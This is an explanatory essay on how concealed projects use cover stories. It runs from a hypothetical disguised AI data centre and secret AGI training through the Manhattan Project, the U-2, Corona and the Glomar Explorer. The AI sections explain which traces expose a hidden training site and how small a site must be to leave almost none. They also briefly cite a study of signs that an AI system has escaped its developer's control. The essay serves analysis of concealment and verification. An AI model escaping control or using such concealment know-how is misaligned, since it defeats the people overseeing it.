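# Concealed AI projects and the public rationales used to hide them

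## What a cover story is and who is asked to believe it

A cover story is a false account that explains the visible traces of something people want to hide. In technology, they are usually hiding a concealed project, meaning one whose leaders hide its existence, purpose, sponsor or capability from people it affects. Governments have told cover stories about weapons, aircraft and satellites since at least the 1940s. In the 2020s, AI companies have also been suspected of telling them, including about the data centres (buildings full of computers) where they train their models.

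In 1992 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose secrecy bulletin criticised excessive classification, printed part of a draft Pentagon manual for contractors that included rules for cover stories. The clause in FAS's *Cover Stories* allowed them for programmes whose existence was secret, but said they "must be believable" and must reveal nothing about the true nature of the contract. These conditions are in tension because a believable story has to account for what people can see, which comes from the real work.

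### One site, three ways of hiding it

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a large data centre outside a small town and secretly trains a powerful AI model there. The townspeople can see the construction, the new power line and the rows of fans on the roof, and they ask what the place is for.

The company can refuse to answer. FAS reported that contractors to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, were advised that the best response to a question about the agency was "no comment". Refusing avoids a lie but leaves the fans and the power line unexplained, so people guess, and some guess right.

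A company can call an AI site a weather-modelling centre, although nobody there forecasts weather. That is a cover story, and a fairly good one, because weather models do run on large computers that need a lot of power and cooling.

The third way is to make the weather work real. Suppose the company rents a tenth of its machines to a forecasting service and tells the town that forecasters work at the site. This is true, and a visiting reporter could meet one of them. The company is giving a partial rationale, a true reason stated in public while another important reason is left out. This is much harder to discredit than the cover story, which one curious visitor could disprove.

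A misleading omission is also harder to identify, since every public explanation leaves something out. A workable test is whether the missing reason would have changed what the listener did. If the county would have refused the building permit or attached safety conditions to it had it known about the AI model, the omission matters; otherwise, the company was just being brief.

The distinction is less clear when a company sets up the weather work only to have something to show. The meteorologist is then a prop, and the claim that the site's purpose is forecasting is false, even if it produces many forecasts. A prop can be as large as the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA passed off as a deep-sea mining vessel.

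### Existence, purpose, sponsor, capability

The invented company hides its site's purpose. It could hide other things instead, and the choice affects how much explaining it has to do.

Hiding a project's existence is the most demanding kind of concealment. In its manual for contractors on tightly restricted work, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 1995) distinguished two types of "special access programme". Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, though its details stay classified, but only authorised people may know that an unacknowledged one exists. An acknowledged programme can contain an unacknowledged part.

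A project's sponsor can stay hidden even when everything else about the project is visible. The DoD manual allows for cases in which both the contract and the contractor's link to the agency behind it remain classified. According to FAS, some programmes kept a special telephone line, which staff answered with "Hello" or "Good morning" and never the company's name. Ordinary commercial secrecy can have the same effect without a false story. Epoch AI, a research institute that catalogues AI data centres, notes in its *Methodology* that even a perfect analysis of a building sometimes does not reveal who uses it, because AI companies' deals to rent computing power are often secret.

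AI companies can hide their models' capabilities more easily than anything else. A developer may build a model and use it internally without releasing it to the public. It could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the AI Futures Project guessed that three to nine months typically passed between when a leading capability first existed and when it was announced. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks.) Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected companies to release them.

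An AI company that hides a stronger model needs hardly any cover story. The public already knows why it has buildings, chips and researchers, and the model can run in the same buildings without outsiders seeing anything odd.

### The traces that need explaining

A new site needs a cover story that accounts for what outsiders can learn about it. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by a combination of three features: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The generators are usually diesel, so the builder normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may give the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. A claim that the site is for weather modelling can explain all of this, provided it also fits the size of the electricity supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements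 About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing, at about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* equates a gigawatt with the demand of a million American homes, so 130 megawatts would supply about 130,000. A neighbour may believe that weather forecasting needs that much power, but an engineer at the power company might not.

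The smallest sites need no cover story, because nothing about their appearance prompts people to ask what they are for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. At 1,000, it can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 it fits inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior.

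Chip sales leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres also contain many other specialised components, and that their manufacturers' records could expose a hidden site.

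Hiring is a subtler trace of a hidden project. If the supposed weather centre advertises for specialists in training language models and hires no meteorologists, its job notices contradict its stated purpose. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of public clues that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, includes shifts in a company's hiring, purchasing or research that depart from its stated plans. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) applies similar reasoning to money. A laboratory that suddenly seeks vastly more funding has probably found a way to use it, and a government that starts pouring opaque funds into private partnerships may believe that AGI is within reach. The paper concedes that the government may be wrong, so its spending is evidence of what officials believe and only indirectly of what they have.

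When AI researchers stop publishing, it is only weak evidence of a concealed project. *More Than Half of AI Start-ups Have Never Published a Research Paper* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis of all 317 AI companies privately valued at over a billion dollars between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers. The study did not count blog posts, where many companies now announce their results. It is therefore ordinary for an AI company to publish no papers. It is slightly stronger evidence when a researcher who published every few months for ten years stops, though taking a job at an ordinary AI company would explain that too.

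An AI project needs an elaborate cover story mostly when it involves training or running a very large model. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A team looking for new methods could work in a rented office and leave outsiders almost nothing to notice.

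### Four groups and what each one knows

"The public" is only one of the audiences for a story, and often the easiest. The people who work on a project fall into groups too. Cleared staff have learned its real purpose from those in charge. Everyone else who works on it is uncleared, and there can be many of them: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those whom a single site involves. In the invented case the knowledge might divide like this:

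| Group | Who they are | What they can see | What they hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Townspeople, county officials, reporters, rival companies | Buildings, permits, the power line | It is a weather-modelling centre |
| Uncleared staff | Electricians, guards, cooling technicians, most office workers | Deliveries, the power load, who comes to work | The same story in more detail, perhaps with a client who wants privacy |
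| Cleared staff | Engineers who train the model | Their own part of the real work | The real purpose, and a reason to keep quiet |
| Leaders | The chief executive, the head of security, any hidden sponsor | The whole plan | Nothing from above: they choose what the others hear |

Uncleared staff are harder to convince than outsiders. A county official reads one application, but an electrician who spends two years inside the building may wonder why a supposed weather centre has so many chips and no forecasters. The 1992 draft rule described the purpose of a cover story as protecting a programme from people without a "need to know", which includes a contractor's own employees as well as newspaper readers.

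Rank does not determine who is cleared. Under the DoD manual, senior managers may apply for access to a programme only if they need information about it, so a vice-president can be uncleared while a junior engineer at the same company is cleared.

The method behind this is compartmentation, which means dividing a project so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Under the DoD rules, a person gets access only if they will contribute "materially and directly", a programme can cap the number of people with access, and one secure site can contain several compartments. At the weather centre, one team might clean up text for the model, another write the training software and a third test what the finished model can do. Only the third would know how capable the model is, and the first might not know that it exists. Fewer people can then leak the whole secret, and *Speculating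 on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak rises with the number who know. Hardly anyone can check what they hear about the parts they do not see, so a cleared engineer is in much the same position with the next compartment as the electrician is with the engineer's.

Cleared staff still need reasons to do the work and to keep quiet about it, and the reasons leaders give them are the inside rationale. The work and the secrecy need separate justifications, because an engineer may agree that the model is worth building but see no need to hide it. The DoD manual required a justification for secrecy in the first briefing, which had to explain why the information needed protection. For unacknowledged programmes, trainers were to put special emphasis on why the programme was unacknowledged. The newcomer then signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which remained binding after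 they left the programme, and even after the secret had appeared in the press, unless the government released them in writing.

The rationale a project gives its own staff can be as incomplete as the one it gives the public. The AI Futures Project predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project would fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder to catch up, and that privately they might also fear being shut down. If they told their engineers about the rivals but not about the risk that regulators would shut the project down, the engineers would know only part of the rationale but would probably think they knew the truth.

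### True reasons and sincere speakers

Whether a story was true and whether the person telling it believed it are separate questions. People tend to confuse them when a story proves false, and call whoever told it a liar.

The weather centre's press officer is not cleared to know what the site really does. When a reporter asks, the officer says that it models the weather, which is false but which the officer believes. Compartmentation puts many people in this position, and a leader who wants a convincing spokesperson has a good reason to choose one who does not know the truth.

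Conversely, an insincere warning can be correct. Suppose the chief executive tells the engineers that foreign spies are after the model, thinking this is nonsense that will keep them quiet, but foreign spies really are after it.

A third possibility, between these two, is that a speaker gives a true reason and believes it, but is acting for a different one. The AI Futures Project imagines the leaders of an AGI project who care only about their own power. It argues that they would ask the US president for help in keeping a dangerous technology out of Chinese hands. The danger could be real and they could know it, but their aim would be to have the president on their side before any employee blew the whistle, so that the employee looked like a traitor. Proof that spies want the technology is therefore not proof that the project is being hidden for that reason.

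Permits, contracts and electricity bills can establish what a site was for. Establishing what a speaker believed or wanted requires private letters, minutes and lists of who had been briefed by what date, and these usually surface much later, if at all. Until then, honest officials come under suspicion along with dishonest ones. The Federation of American Scientists complained that a policy permitting cover stories cast some doubt on every public statement the Defense Department made.

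### Five questions for any case

Cases of concealment come from such different periods and countries that they are hard to compare without a fixed set of questions. These five questions cover most of what needs comparing.

1. **What did the project's leaders hide?** Existence, purpose, sponsor or capability, and often more than one.
2. **What did they tell the public?** Nothing, something false, or something true with a hole in it.
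3. **What did they tell staff?** The answer may differ between cleared and uncleared staff, and from one compartment to the next.
4. **Who had to believe it?** Seldom everybody. The weather centre needs a county board that will grant a permit and a workforce that will not gossip. It may not need to fool a foreign intelligence service, and may have no hope of doing so: the AI Futures Project expects that the Chinese government would learn of a secret American AGI project whether or not the American public did.
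5. **How did it come out?** Through a leak, a defector, an accident, a photograph, a lawsuit, or an official who decided that the secret had served its purpose.

Any answer to the fifth question will be biased because researchers can study only the projects that were exposed. Those cases are good evidence of how cover stories fail, but they can't reliably show how often that happens.

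## The atomic bomb, the spy plane and the spy satellite, 1942 to 1960

Between 1942 and 1960 the United States secretly built the atomic bomb, flew spy planes over the Soviet Union and photographed it from orbit. Each programme left traces that outsiders could see. The leaders of the bomb project relied mostly on keeping people from learning what the traces meant. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said that its spy plane studied the weather. The managers of the satellite programme presented it as space science, and had to do some scientific work to support that story.

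### Half a million workers

The Army carried out most of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to make an atomic bomb, at three sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare kind of uranium that can be used in a bomb. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, which can also be used in one, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. By the end of the war Oak Ridge had 75,000 people and Hanford 50,000, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, yet neither appeared on maps.

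The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took the workforce figures from a once-secret personnel report. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, but more than that worked on it in total because many left and were replaced. Each month, about 20% of construction workers left at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge, along with 6.6% of the workers who ran the Oak Ridge plants. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before it was used, roughly one American in 250. His estimate assumes a steady rate of replacement and counts anyone hired twice as two people.

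General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made sure few workers knew what it was for. At one Oak Ridge plant, young women watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range, and nobody told them their machines were separating uranium. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that he was forbidden to talk to himself because the rules restricted talk between divisions.

Supervisors told most workers only that their jobs would help win the war. In wartime, this partial rationale justified both the work and the secrecy.

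### Rumours, leaks and an exploding ammunition store

The neighbours of Los Alamos heard even less, so they made up explanations. In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, published what he had heard on a holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article. Raper described a guarded city of five or six thousand people and named its scientific director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He reported that mechanics had to pass on each piece of work before finishing it, and that people had heard tremendous explosions. Local theories about the place included poison gas, new explosives and a beam that stopped aircraft engines.

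Nobody in the article guessed that the project was an atomic bomb, but a spy would have learned from it where to look and what kind of scientist was in charge. The military commander at Los Alamos told Groves that thousands of local construction workers had been on the site. The former head of the school that once stood there had also told him that everyone in Santa Fe, the nearest city, knew of some scientific project. Their curiosity had faded after several months without new information.

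Oppenheimer had tried to put out a false story. Robert Serber, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled going to bars in Santa Fe with a few colleagues to spread a rumour that the laboratory was building an electric rocket, but hardly anyone was interested.

The government had more success with newspapers, though it could only ask them to cooperate. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or fission, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Wellerstein notes that the office could rebuke an editor but not fine one. But the request also showed every editor in the country that the subject mattered. After Raper's article appeared, Groves prevented other papers from reprinting it, and the censors stopped a related story in *Time*. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until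 he learned that the columnist was in his sixties.

Smaller leaks were routine. The Army's history of the project, quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*, records investigations of more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information since September 1943. Officers also acted on more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified papers. These counts don't show how much anyone gave away, and most of the people who talked can only have known fragments. Wellerstein credits luck for much of the project's secrecy, because enough pieces were public that an attentive enemy could have put some of them together.

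The project's best-known cover story came near the end. On 16 July 1945 its scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, and people saw the flash more than a hundred miles away. Groves's staff had prepared statements for several outcomes, including one in which the explosion killed people. The commander of the nearby Alamogordo air base issued the mildest one, which said that a remote ammunition store had blown up without hurting anyone, and that the Army might have to move some civilians because the blast had also burst gas shells. The Army invented the gas shells to give itself an excuse to evacuate people if radioactive fallout made that necessary.

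This was a good cover story because it accounted for the light, the noise and a possible evacuation. It also had to last only three weeks, until President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. A general technical account of the project followed on 12 August. Americans then learned of an operation that Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes as "comparable in size to the American automobile industry".

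### What Congress and Stalin knew

Congress had paid for most of this without knowing what it was buying. The project cost about $2 billion. It spent $111 million in August 1944 alone, according to the official history by Hewlett and Anderson. The Army put the money under broad headings such as "Expediting Production". By early 1944 the sums were too large to pass without questions, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the project in February and a few senators in June. They got the money approved without a debate.

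Truman was one of those who did not know. As a senator he led a committee that looked for waste in war contracts, and in June 1943 he asked about the huge plant at Hanford. Stimson telephoned and persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman did not get a proper explanation until April 1945, after he became president.

Soviet intelligence had known about the project for years by then. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British team, described the design of the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on information independently. Compartmentation was weaker at Los Alamos than at the production plants because Oppenheimer wanted scientists from different groups to discuss one another's problems. But Fuchs needed to know a great deal for his own job, and even strict compartmentation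 could not have stopped him from passing that on. When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little surprise.

The project's own workers, the press and most of Congress therefore knew too little to expose it, but a cleared physicist who wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb could still pass on its secrets.

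### The weather plane

The U-2 was a jet with very long wings that the aircraft company Lockheed built for the CIA to photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. It was harder to leave unexplained because it flew from bases in countries such as West Germany and Turkey, where local people and reporters could see it.

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's civilian aviation research agency, let its name be used in the U-2's cover story. In May 1956 its director, Hugh Dryden, announced that a new Lockheed aircraft would study high-altitude weather, including turbulence and the jet stream. This was partly true, since U-2s did carry instruments and NACA used their measurements in a 1957 report on turbulence. But weather research was a false explanation for the flights over Soviet missile sites.

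Dryden and the pilots knew the U-2's real purpose, though researchers could work on the turbulence data without knowing it. The CIA recruited the pilots from the Air Force, which let them resign and fly as civilians. Unlike the women who monitored dials at Oak Ridge, a captured pilot could tell the Soviets what the work was for.

The U-2's cover story, that it was doing weather research, did not fool the Soviet government. Soviet radar tracked the plane's first flight over the country on 4 July 1956, and Moscow sent a diplomatic protest within a week. It stayed fairly quiet in public because a louder complaint would have revealed that its air defences could not reach the plane. The cover story lasted almost four years because of this restraint, since no other government could disprove it.

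Some advisers had seen the risk. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach's official CIA history of the U-2, James Killian and Edwin Land, two of President Eisenhower's scientific advisers, proposed in 1956 that if a plane was lost, the government should admit to the flights and say that it made them to guard against surprise attack. Richard Bissell, who ran the programme for the CIA, kept the weather story. His staff drafted statements for several kinds of accident, but planned to say that the plane had been doing weather research even if its pilot was captured. CIA officials thought it very unlikely that a pilot would survive.

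### Seven days in May 1960

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, deep inside Russia. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had taken off from Pakistan and was heading for Norway. He parachuted to the ground alive.

On 3 May American officials announced that a weather plane was missing in Turkey. They said it belonged to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which had replaced NACA in 1958, and that its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. On 5 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his parliament that Soviet forces had shot down an American aircraft, but he did not mention the pilot. NASA then said that the plane had been studying wind gusts and that the pilot had last reported from near Lake Van, in eastern Turkey. The State Department suggested that he might have fainted and drifted across the border on autopilot.

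On 6 May NASA showed reporters in California a U-2 painted with NASA markings, and a State Department spokesman said the United States had never deliberately violated Soviet airspace. The next day Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had talked, and that Soviet investigators had the plane's film. He said he had held this back to see what the Americans would say.

The State Department then admitted that the plane had probably been gathering intelligence, but claimed that nobody in Washington had authorised the flight. This second story lasted two days, until Secretary of State Christian Herter acknowledged on 9 May that the flights had presidential approval. On 11 May Eisenhower took responsibility himself, and the Soviets put the wreckage on show in a Moscow park. A summit in Paris collapsed on 16 May, and Powers was tried in public in August.

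Each added detail about Lake Van, the oxygen trouble and the gusts of wind gave the Soviet government another claim it could disprove, because it held the pilot. Officials assumed that he was dead and kept issuing statements without any way to check. The ammunition story in New Mexico was also false, but no hostile government held a witness who could contradict it.

### A satellite programme in plain sight

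By the time Powers crashed, Bissell was already running a program to replace the U-2. The CIA's *CORONA PROGRAM HISTORY VOLUME II GOVERNMENTAL ACTIVITIES* (1976) records that presidential advisers had warned in October 1957 that the plane would probably be obsolete over the Soviet Union by spring 1959. Its replacement, Corona, was a satellite that photographed the ground and dropped the film back to Earth in a capsule. The CIA and the Air Force managed it together, as they had the U-2.

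The US government could not hide the Corona satellite's existence. People could watch the rockets leave Vandenberg Air Force Base, on the Californian coast, and ships and aircraft had to collect the satellite's capsules from the Pacific. Worse, Corona had begun as part of WS-117L, a programme that the Air Force had discussed openly and that was widely understood to be for reconnaissance satellites.

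The government publicly cancelled the Air Force's plans for a quick reconnaissance satellite in February 1958, in a memorandum from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's new research office. The same memorandum allowed test flights on the same type of rocket, including some to recover "biological specimens". Bissell's staff then restarted the cancelled satellite in secret. The CIA paid its share through the U-2's accounts so that its finance office would not ask about a new project.

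ARPA's test flights became a programme called Discoverer. A top-secret cover plan of 8 December, from the files of the National Reconnaissance Office (1958), shows how much explaining this required. The planners wanted the public to see Discoverer as a practical platform for space experiments, separate from the reconnaissance work that the Air Force had already advertised. They rejected simple silence because it would encourage speculation. Silence would also do nothing about the many engineers, officers and recovery crews who had no need to know the truth but were well placed to guess it. These people needed "a convincing alternate explanation", and a fuller one than the public got. The plan gave each group a reason that fitted what it had noticed:

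| Who might ask | What they had noticed | What they would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Rockets leaving Vandenberg | Tests of space vehicles, some with animals aboard |
| Uncleared engineers and officers | Payloads they could not see | Secret experiments, for example in navigation or early warning |
| Recovery crews | A capsule they must not open | Delicate equipment that only specialists could handle |
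| Space experts | An orbit over the poles, and so over the Soviet Union | Safety rules that ruled out launching east |
| People who had seen a camera | The camera | A study of the stars, kept secret because others might mistake it for spying |

The planners also arranged leaks. Lockheed, which built the satellite, had a secret off-site workshop whose staff had at first pretended to work for a helicopter company. Under the new plan, the staff would send other departments written requests for data on ten subjects, some real and some invented, so that colleagues would conclude the workshop was building experiments. The planners admitted that some of their stories were poor, and called one, about equipment for jamming Soviet radar, "a rather thin excuse" that would fool only non-specialists.

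The planners also worried that if announcements promised scientific data, scientists would claim a right to see it, so press releases about the real Corona flights were to stress hardware testing. A few flights would be open to reporters, partly to win their cooperation and partly to bore them, in the hope that Vandenberg would eventually stop being news.

### The mouse house and the monkey mansion

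The cover story required real animals, so General Electric, which made the capsule that brought the film home, also designed life-support systems to fit in the same space. Its engineers called them the "mouse house" and the "monkey mansion". Clausen and Miller (2012), two former managers of the company's capsule work, gathered recollections from people who built them. Their editors chose not to check these recollections against documents, so they are better evidence of what it was like to work on the cover than of dates and decisions.

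The work took considerable effort. Marvin Clarke, who ran the engineering group, had 51 positions to fill, though his staff also worked on the capsule itself. General Electric and Lockheed spent the spring of 1958 fighting over who would build the animal payloads. John Hoffnagle, who designed the compartments, could not find a camera small enough to film a monkey in orbit, so he designed one. In September 1959 his team put a live monkey into a vacuum chamber for a simulated mission. After about ten hours it had trouble breathing because a frozen valve had disrupted the oxygen supply, and the team later stopped the test to find the fault. The next month an Air Force officer accepted the capsule and said he would fly it.

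The Air Force never flew a monkey on Discoverer. The 1958 plan set aside five vehicles for biomedical flights: two for mice, one for a primate and two as spares. Discoverer 2, in April 1959, carried only a "mechanical mouse", a device with about the same weight and body heat as a real mouse. Discoverer 3 carried four live mice in June, but failed to reach orbit. A caption in Clausen and Miller's book wrongly places the mice in orbit.

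Cost was one reason Discoverer carried so few animals. In August 1958 the cost of the animal capsules helped prompt a meeting between the budget director, the deputy secretary of defense and Bissell. The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed spending, accepted the programme's revised estimates only after hearing that the Air Force would pay for the biomedical flights. ARPA later decided to cancel two of the three then planned, to free money for other launches. Oppenheimer's cover story about electric rockets had cost a few drinks in Santa Fe, but Discoverer's was expensive enough to compete for money with the satellites it was supposed to protect.

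### Who believed in Discoverer

Clausen writes that the life-support staff had no idea that film would replace their animals. Hoffnagle learned this only later, but Clarke remembered urging an Air Force colonel to give General Electric the animal contract because the company needed a cover for its reconnaissance capsule. Nobody told George Christopher, who led the later monkey tests, that his project was a decoy, but he began to suspect it because security was so much more relaxed than on other work. He later called the monkey tests a waste of money, although he also thought the cover worked because the biomedical research was real.

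Christopher's suspicion points to a problem with real decoys. If the managers guard the decoy as closely as the secret project, they have to pay for tight security on both. If they guard it less, staff who have seen both kinds of security may notice the difference.

The Soviets had one chance to inspect the decoy, when Discoverer 2's capsule came down far too early and apparently landed on Spitsbergen, an Arctic island with a Soviet mining camp. Edward Miller recalled that an Air Force team gave witnesses coloured crayons, and that each separately drew a gold bucket under an orange and silver parachute. Rumour had it that Soviet miners took the capsule, though Khrushchev's son later denied it. Anyone who opened it would have found a life-support system and a fake mouse, which supported the cover story, whereas the spy camera in Powers's plane contradicted the weather story. The capsule's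 harmless contents were partly luck, because a capsule from a later flight would have held film.

Clausen doubts that Discoverer ever fooled the Soviet government. Rockets gain speed from the Earth's rotation when they fly east. Discoverer's rockets gave up that gain by flying south, which suits a satellite meant to pass over the whole planet. The satellites also passed over important targets at noon, when the light was best. The cover story was that the rockets flew south for safety, since a rocket going east from Vandenberg would cross southern California and Mexico. That was true, but the problem arose only because the programme launched from Vandenberg, which its managers had picked in March 1958 as the best site for Corona. A Soviet engineer could have seen through the explanation by asking why they had not used Florida.

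Clausen suspects that the cover story was meant for audiences outside Moscow. Governments were still arguing over whether a country owned the space above it, and a harmless science satellite could help establish a right to pass overhead. He also suggests that Eisenhower wanted to hide the satellite's abilities from his own allies. The 1958 plan gives a more immediate reason. Foreign hostility to overflights had grown so strong that senior American officials might cancel Corona if people kept associating it with reconnaissance. In that case the story had to sway foreign opinion and reassure nervous officials in Washington, but it did not have to fool Moscow.

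The cover story did work on the engineers' families and neighbours. Clausen says none of them had any idea about the reconnaissance mission until the government declassified it in 1995.

Corona recovered its first film in August 1960, the month of Powers's trial, after more than a year of failures. Success made the cover story harder to maintain. The programme launched 145 times before it ended in 1972, and experiments with four live mice and a mechanical one could not explain so many flights. Early in 1962, after Discoverer 38, the Air Force dropped the Discoverer name. It kept announcing launches but said only that the payloads were secret.

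## The mining ship and the flying saucers, 1969 to 2025

In the summer of 1974 the CIA tried to lift a sunken Soviet submarine off the Pacific floor while the public believed that its ship was there to mine metal. The operation did include a little mining, just as Discoverer had carried a few mice to support its cover story. But the mining story also worried mining companies and diplomats, who had their own plans for the seabed. In the following decade, at least one US Air Force officer spread stories about flying saucers to hide secret aircraft, and other officers told some of their colleagues that the saucers were real.

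### A submarine three miles down

The K-129, a diesel-powered Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles, left its base on the Kamchatka Peninsula in early March 1968. It sank that month with its whole crew, about 1,560 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy searched for it without success. According to *Submerged*, Milgrom's history of the engineers who later worked on the recovery, American underwater microphones had recorded the sound of an implosion, and the US Navy used the recordings to locate the wreck to within five nautical miles. An American submarine then found and photographed it.

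The K-129 was an old design, but it carried code machines and nuclear warheads. According to Bennett (2024), in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, a former director of the National Security Agency later called the code equipment "the driving factor" behind the recovery. The CIA took charge in July 1969 and named the effort Project Azorian. The agency's internal history, summarised in *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010), shows that in August 1969 the CIA's director put all information about the work into a special compartment called "Jennifer", which reporters later mistook for the name of the operation.

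By late 1970 the engineers had settled on a method. A very large ship would stop above the wreck, lower a steel claw on three miles of pipe, grip a 1,750-ton section of the submarine and pull it up into a chamber inside the ship's hull. Officials at first gave the plan a 10% chance of success. The ship would have to stay in one place for weeks, and the Soviet navy was likely to investigate.

### Why manganese

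Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that also contain nickel, cobalt and other useful metals. They lie at depths of 14,000 to 17,000 feet, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project Jennifer*, and the K-129 lay at about 16,500. A mining ship would plausibly lower a collecting machine on a long pipe, wait for it to fill and raise it through an opening in the hull. The mining story therefore accounted for the ship's size, its pipe, the opening in its hull and its long mid-ocean stops.

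Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet Submarine* quotes a May 1974 memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that explained the choice of mining. Ocean mining was a new industry that might become very profitable, and no company seemed to have started building equipment for it. Outsiders therefore had no real mining ship to compare with the CIA's.

The cover story also required someone to pose as the ship's owner, and in November 1970 the industrialist Howard Hughes agreed to do it. Hughes was rich enough to pay for such a ship. Marine Technology News' *A Project Called Azorian* (2025) adds that his company was privately owned, so it had no shareholders who might ask why it was spending so much on nodules. His reputation could also explain anything odd that people noticed about the ship. According to the memorandum to Kissinger, Hughes habitually worked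 in secret, and press reports about him ranged from the truth to "utter fiction".

Hughes lent his name to the project but had no other involvement. Global Marine, an offshore drilling company, designed the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, and the Sun shipyard in Chester, Pennsylvania, built it. It was expected to cost between $50 million and $100 million, when an average ship cost $12 million, and the yard's staff could also attribute the high price to Hughes.

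### Buckets of nodules for the cameras

Hughes's representatives held a ceremony to transfer the ship's title from Global Marine to Hughes, and a public relations office publicised its arrivals and departures. Some of the crew actually collected nodules, and newspapers around the world printed photographs of them posing on the dock with buckets of nodules. The *Economist* wrote of a race for the riches of the deep sea, and *New Scientist* reported that the ship could suck up 5,000 tons of ore a day.

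According to *The Glomar Explorer* (Thaler, 2023), the text of a talk by a deep-sea ecologist, the CIA went beyond publicity and paid for research into whether seabed mining could make money. It also held scientific meetings on the subject through intermediaries, and Soviet scientists attended some of them. It sent research ships to the general area of the wreck, partly to see how the Soviets would react.

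The claw was the only piece of equipment that could not be passed off as mining equipment if anyone saw it, because it was shaped to fit a submarine. Lockheed therefore assembled it inside a covered barge about 300 feet long, under the cover name Hughes Mining Barge. The crew sank the barge in shallow water, moved the Explorer over it and lifted the claw straight up into the ship.

### What the engineers believed

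Most of the people who designed and built the ship did not know what it was for. Milgrom describes how several engineers who had studied at the University of Michigan found out at different times and in different ways.

Charles Cannon worked on the hull for Global Marine and at first believed that Hughes wanted to mine manganese. He tracked the ship's weight and balance, and after construction had begun, he found that the ship would have almost no stability while lifting its load. He and the chief designer, John Graham, flew to CIA headquarters to explain that they had to widen the ship by ten feet. The wider ship could not fit through the Panama Canal, so it had to sail around South America to reach California. When Cannon was told about the submarine, the secrecy made him "personally uncomfortable".

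Charles Canby, Cannon's friend from university, had instructions to add a huge opening to the bottom of the ship. He thought this was strange but didn't question it. He later left the company, missed the work and joined the ship's crew in Bermuda in 1973 as an ordinary seaman, still expecting to mine manganese. He crossed two oceans on the ship and learned its real purpose only after it reached Long Beach, California, which he compared to "hearing the facts of life for the first time". He later said the cover story was thick enough for anybody to believe.

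John Hollett caused the CIA more trouble because he was good at his job. Global Marine had hired him to find customers for its mining technology, and the US Navy was an obvious prospect because it did a great deal of work in deep water. Hollett did not know that the Navy was involved in secret work of the same kind, and his sales effort brought him too close to it. Because he could have exposed the project by accident, his boss reprimanded him and then got him a security clearance.

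Hollett's clearance also needed a cover story. CIA investigators pretended to represent Hughes when they asked Hollett's friends and neighbours about his drinking, marriage and temperament. Several friends and neighbours rang Hollett to ask why Howard Hughes was so interested in him. Hollett had believed the mining story himself, and he now used its most useful feature, Hughes's reputation, to deceive his friends, telling them that this was simply what Hughes was like.

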